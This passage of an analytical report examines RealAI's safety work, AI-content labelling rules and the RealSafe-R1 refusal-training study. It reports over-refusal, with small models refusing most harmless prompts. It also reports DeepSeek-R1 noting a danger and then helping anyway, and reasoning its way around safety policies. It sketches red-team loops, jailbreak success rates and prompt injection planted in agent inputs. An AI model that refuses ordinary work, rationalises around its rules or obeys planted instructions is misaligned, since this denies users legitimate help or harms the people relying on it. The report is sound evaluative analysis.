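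The 2025 measures require two kinds of label. One is visible or audible, such as a notice on a video's opening frame. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and records that the content is synthetic and which service produced it. Companies that offer generation services must add both, and these would include ShengShu, the video company linked to Zhu. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then make the user's responsibilities clear and keep a record for at least six months. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

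Platforms that distribute content must check it for the hidden label. If they find one, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none, but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

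A label from an honest provider is much more reliable than a detector's estimate, because the provider knows where the file came from. Labelling costs little and doesn't become less accurate as generators improve. Xiao welcomed it in 2023 and expected it to help the market for virtual presenters without reducing their commercial value.

But labels depend on cooperation. A criminal can run an open-source generator that adds no labels, and a screen recording of a labelled video doesn't carry over the original metadata. In a live call there may be no file to inspect. Labelling would not have helped against the fraudsters in Hong Kong or the virtual camera in Hangzhou, so banks still need detection. Platforms also need it, since they can't find "other traces of generation" in an unlabelled video without a detector. The labelling measures may therefore bring more business to companies like RealAI,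 which already examines suspected AI content for internet regulators.

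## Large-model security: the leaders' argument and the RealSafe-R1 experiment

Tian has said publicly that careful customers won't use AI for serious work until someone makes it safe, and RealAI's work on language models follows from that claim. In April 2025, researchers from RealAI, Tsinghua and two other universities released RealSafe-R1, a set of models they had trained to refuse harmful requests. Three of the paper's six authors list RealAI as an affiliation, though neither Tian nor Zhu is an author. The paper gives the kind of detailed figures that the company's publicity lacks.

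### Tian's argument in 2024 and 2026

When RealAI launched RealBelieve in June 2024, Tian told TMTPost that large models had very few typical uses in serious settings because of worries about safety. Tian said nobody would trust AI in those settings until developers solved the problems of safety and control. Tian also said that any advance towards superintelligence would need a comprehensive safety system, that companies which pressed on without one could endanger humanity, and that people might not get another chance to deal with the problem if they didn't do so now.

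The commercial argument and the warning about humanity don't fit together very well. If nobody will use unsafe AI for serious work, developers have a strong financial reason to make it safe, and the problem should partly correct itself. The warning assumes that companies will build unsafe AI anyway and find customers for it. Tian could correctly reply that cautious banks and reckless developers both exist. But a bank's need for tested software, though a reason to buy RealAI's products, is little evidence that those products would help with superintelligence.

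By August 2026 Tian was talking about products. Beijing Youth Daily presents the red-team model and the guardrails as RealAI's answer to problems such as hallucination and leaked data. A red-team model usually works in a loop. It writes a prompt meant to cause a failure, the target model answers, and a scorer rates the answer. The red-team model then tries variations on the prompts that came closest to working, and engineers use the successful attacks to build a filter or retrain the target.

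The newspaper doesn't name the models that RealAI attacked or give a success rate. It describes the guardrails as ensuring trustworthy and controllable output, which is more than the RealSafe-R1 results would support. Tian added that RealAI hopes to release new safety products as embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) develops. The article doesn't mention superintelligence, but it is very short, so this isn't much evidence that Tian has changed position.

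Tian's company sells the remedy for the problem Tian describes.

### Zhu's position

Zhu's views on model security appear mainly in research papers written with colleagues. In the 2020 paper on third-generation AI, Zhang Bo, Zhu and Su Hang treated vulnerability to attack as a defect of deep learning itself that required a different kind of AI to fix. This view is more radical than Tian's, since a guardrail leaves the underlying model largely unchanged and tries to catch its failures or train them away.

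Zhu's more recent work is closer to the company's. STAIR, a 2025 method, trains a language model to reason about whether a request is dangerous before it answers. Zhu is the last of the paper's ten authors. Dong Yinpeng of Tsinghua University, who led the work and is also the last author of RealSafe-R1, explained its purpose in a July 2026 interview with the technology outlet DeepTech. Safety training often makes a model worse at other things, an effect that researchers call the alignment tax. Dong's team thought that some dangerous requests are hard to recognise without careful thought, even for people, so reasoning would improve the model's judgements and lower the alignment tax. Dong said that it did, though it was slower than deciding at once.

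STAIR is evidence of what Zhu works on, but not of whether Zhu agrees with Tian about customers' trust or the urgency of superintelligence. Dong's remarks in the interview represent only Dong's views.

### Safety first, or safety alongside

Other Chinese specialists share Tian's alarm but draw different conclusions. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence called for clear goals, funding and action on catastrophic risks, because there were already plenty of statements and petitions. Huang Tiejun, the academy's chairman, wanted a five-level scale of AI capabilities and more international cooperation. These are tasks for governments and research institutes, whereas Tian gives a larger role to companies that test and protect particular systems.

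The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, argues for building safety into development. Its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) describes development as a flywheel that needs a safety "core" if growth is to last. Tian's 2024 language suggests a stricter order, in which safety is solved before serious use begins. In practice, RealAI tests a customer's model, hardens it and lets the customer go ahead, which is very close to the institute's position.

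Some scientists are more worried about what attackers will do with AI than about whether customers trust it. In April 2026, the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio met other researchers in London, including Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. They signed a statement warning that groups with limited skills could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to the institute's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The protection a bank buys for its own chatbot doesn't stop an attacker from using somebody else's model.

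### Serious use in 2026

Tian's claim about serious use is easier to check than the one about superintelligence. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). This figure shows mass use but doesn't measure serious use, because it includes people who only ask for things like recipes.

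Better evidence comes from particular industries. In *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究*, Wei Guanghui (魏光辉) and colleagues (2026) tested a risk-assessment method on a large model used in the power sector. Guan Jiahao (关佳浩, 2026) reports in *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, are in practical use in hotels, manufacturing and transport. RealAI's own government policy model is also a counterexample, since it was in use in Beijing by April 2024, two months before Tian spoke.

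So people do use AI in serious settings before its safety problems are solved, contrary to Tian's claim. Those problems plainly remain. Xinhua (新华网, 2026) reported in *大语言模型“安全体检”报告为AI治理提供参考* that a Chinese evaluation of language models from around the world found several kinds of hazard in some of them. A weaker version of Tian's claim, that worries about safety slow adoption, may still be right. But cost, errors and old computer systems also slow it, and Tian gave no figures that would separate these causes. If anything, the record since 2024 better fits Tian's other warning, about companies pressing ahead.

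### Teaching smaller models to refuse

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, noticed that R1 often mentioned a danger in its reasoning and then helped anyway. When asked how to hold a large event without the police finding out, R1 wrote that the plan might be illegal, then recommended encrypted messages. The researchers concluded that R1 could already recognise many harmful requests but had no clear rule for what to do about them.

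One possible remedy was to show R1 a set of written safety policies and let it decide whether to refuse. When the team did this, R1 sometimes reasoned its way around the policies by putting a request in a less restricted category. They then chose a simpler method:

1. They collected requests that a model should clearly refuse, including jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer a request it should refuse.
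2. They told R1 to look for illegal or unethical risks as it reasoned, to refuse plainly if a risk was obvious, and otherwise to do what the user asked.
3. They threw away every response without an explicit refusal. This left 10,000 refusals of direct requests and 5,000 refusals of jailbreaks, each with R1's reasoning attached.
4. They trained five smaller models on these examples.

DeepSeek had made those smaller models by training existing models on R1's output. They have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the full R1 is many times larger. RealSafe-R1 is therefore a safer version of those smaller models, and the results may not carry over to R1 itself.

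In training, a model processes each example one word or word fragment at a time and estimates the probability of each possible next fragment. The penalty follows the same formula as for deepfake detectors, but p is now the probability the model gave to the fragment R1 wrote. The team trained each model on the 15,000 examples once and adjusted it after each batch of 128, so each model was adjusted fewer than 120 times.

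They used R1's own writing to avoid the alignment tax. Most older collections of safe answers consist of short refusals, and a reasoning model trained on those learns a style that doesn't suit it. The smaller models had already learned from R1's long chains of reasoning, so more text of the same kind should disturb them less.

### What the training achieved

Zhang and colleagues gave the models 313 malicious prompts and scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no harmful help. The largest model's score on the plain prompts fell from 0.25 to 0.00. The team also disguised the prompts with two jailbreak methods. The score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 with a method that rewords requests automatically, and from 0.61 to 0.10 with one that uses misleading persuasion.

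The improvement was smaller on 254 harmful prompts taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. The largest model refused 49.6% of them before training and 67.8% afterwards, but it still fully answered 31.8%. These results are probably a better guide than the 0.00 for a company that wants to know how a model will behave with its own users.

The claim that the models kept their reasoning ability is mostly right. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the largest model went from 95.9% to 95.7%, a difference of one problem. On AIME 2024, a much harder set of 30 problems, three of the five models got worse, one stayed the same and one improved. These changes were all equivalent to less than two problems, so they could easily be noise. Coding scores fell for all five models, by the equivalent of one to six problems out of 166. Each drop is small, but a drop in every model is harder to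 attribute to chance.

This is slightly harder to see in the paper's average for general ability, which rose from 69.7 to 70.3 for the largest model. The average rose only because it includes a truthfulness test, on which the model gained almost eight points. The average of the other four tests, which cover mathematics, science and coding, fell from 71.0 to 69.9.

### Refusing harmless requests

The main drawback of the training was over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues measured it with XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. For example, the largest RealSafe-R1 model refused to answer a question about how best to "execute a risky plan".

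The table gives the share of prompts that each model fully refused before and after training. The last column subtracts the refusal rate for harmless prompts from the rate for harmful ones, as a rough measure of how well the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart.

| Parameters | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 17.5 → 13.5 |
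| 7 billion | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 27.1 → 9.2 |
| 8 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 17.7 → 51.4 |
| 14 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 19.7 → 63.4 |
| 32 billion | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 21.7 → 62.2 |

The three larger models became much better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but the two smallest became worse at it because they learned to refuse nearly everything. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 21 of the 250 harmless prompts before training and 222 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call the change in refusals of harmless prompts "a slight increase", which understates it. Even the largest model's refusals almost quadrupled, from 12 to 47.

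The smallest model did best under the rewording attack, scoring 0.02 against 0.27 for the largest, but it also refused 72% of harmless questions, and a model that refuses that often will resist most attacks.

Zhang and colleagues suspect, probably rightly, that the cause is the lack of ordinary requests in the training data. All 15,000 examples end in a refusal, so a model can reduce its penalty by refusing every request. A deepfake detector that learns to look for blurred jawlines relies on the same kind of shortcut. To fix this, the team planned to add harmless requests with helpful answers. Model size can't be the whole explanation, given the jump between the 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek built the first on Alibaba's Qwen and the second on Meta's Llama, and this difference may matter more.

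XSTest overstates the problem for everyday use, because its harmless prompts are designed to confuse models and most real questions look nothing like them. But some of RealAI's customers do ask similar questions. Police officers ask about crimes, and bank staff ask how fraud works. If a model refused to answer a fifth of such questions, those customers would have a new reason to distrust AI.

A rival method, SafeChain, refused too little. At 8 billion parameters, it refused only 0.4% of the harmless prompts, against 35.6% for RealSafe-R1, but only 25% of the harmful ones, against 87%. Zhang and colleagues consider RealSafe-R1's trade-off more balanced, but that depends on the use. A public chatbot for teenagers could reasonably accept far more needless refusals than a research assistant could.

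There is one comparison I would expect a buyer to ask for, and the paper doesn't have it.

Zhang and colleagues did not test how much the safety instruction they gave R1 would reduce harm if given to the untrained models. Without this test, it is unclear how much of the improvement required training.

### DeepSeek's account and outside tests

In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rates the model's built-in safety as moderate and says that adding its risk controls raises it. Those controls operate outside the model, so they protect people who use DeepSeek's own service. R1 is also free to download, and people who run their own copy have to supply their own controls. RealSafe-R1 is most useful to them because its protection is in the model's weights and comes with the download.

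Outside results fit the word "moderate" quite well. In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues tested 26 models and found that attacks on R1 succeeded 48% of the time. The rate was 30–42% for four closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 54–74% for the other open reasoning models. The team is independent of DeepSeek but has members at Tsinghua. It didn't test RealSafe-R1.

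Chen and colleagues also compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. Attacks succeeded only 37% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning relative, which suggests that learning to reason made R1 easier to attack. Results for the smaller R1 models were mixed. Compared with the models DeepSeek built them from, one was much easier to attack, one slightly easier, one exactly the same and one slightly harder.

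The trade-off in RealSafe-R1 also applies to newer models. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a detector that switches it to a less capable mode when a question touches on a sensitive field. Dong calls this a compromise with obvious limits, because the detector also catches many normal questions about biology and AI, and some attackers can still get around it. Dong thinks the main difficulty for commercial models is that nobody can clearly separate dangerous abilities from useful ones.

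### From answers to actions

RealSafe-R1 was trained to refuse in words, and all its safety scores measure text. An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, for instance by deleting a file or sending money. Dong's research has moved to agents for this reason, and because their mistakes may be impossible to undo. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey revised in April 2026, also covers both agents and large models.

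An attacker may not need to talk to an agent directly, because instructions can be planted in the material it handles. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) describes 14,560 controlled runs of DeepSeek's agent software, in which planted instructions could reach the agent by several routes. Training a model to refuse openly harmful requests offers little protection if the planted instruction looks like an ordinary step in the task.

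Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, argued at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that people pay too much attention to the model and too little to the system around it. Guan reports that Du warned against taking "usable" to mean "safe to use" in finance, power and government, where a fault in the data, tools or permissions can cause others. Wei Kai, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, expects agents to need identity checks, limits on permissions, records of their actions and a quick response when something goes wrong.

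Tencent already sells much of this. Zhao Guangli (赵广立, 2026), in *腾讯朱殿君*, reports that the company filters what goes into and out of its models, confines agents to a closed environment and grants each permission separately. Tencent has the same commercial interest in the argument as Tian does, and far more customers. RealAI's published work is strongest in attacking and retraining models. If Du is right, customers who use agents will also need protection for everything the model is connected to, and Tian's planned products for robots will need it even more.
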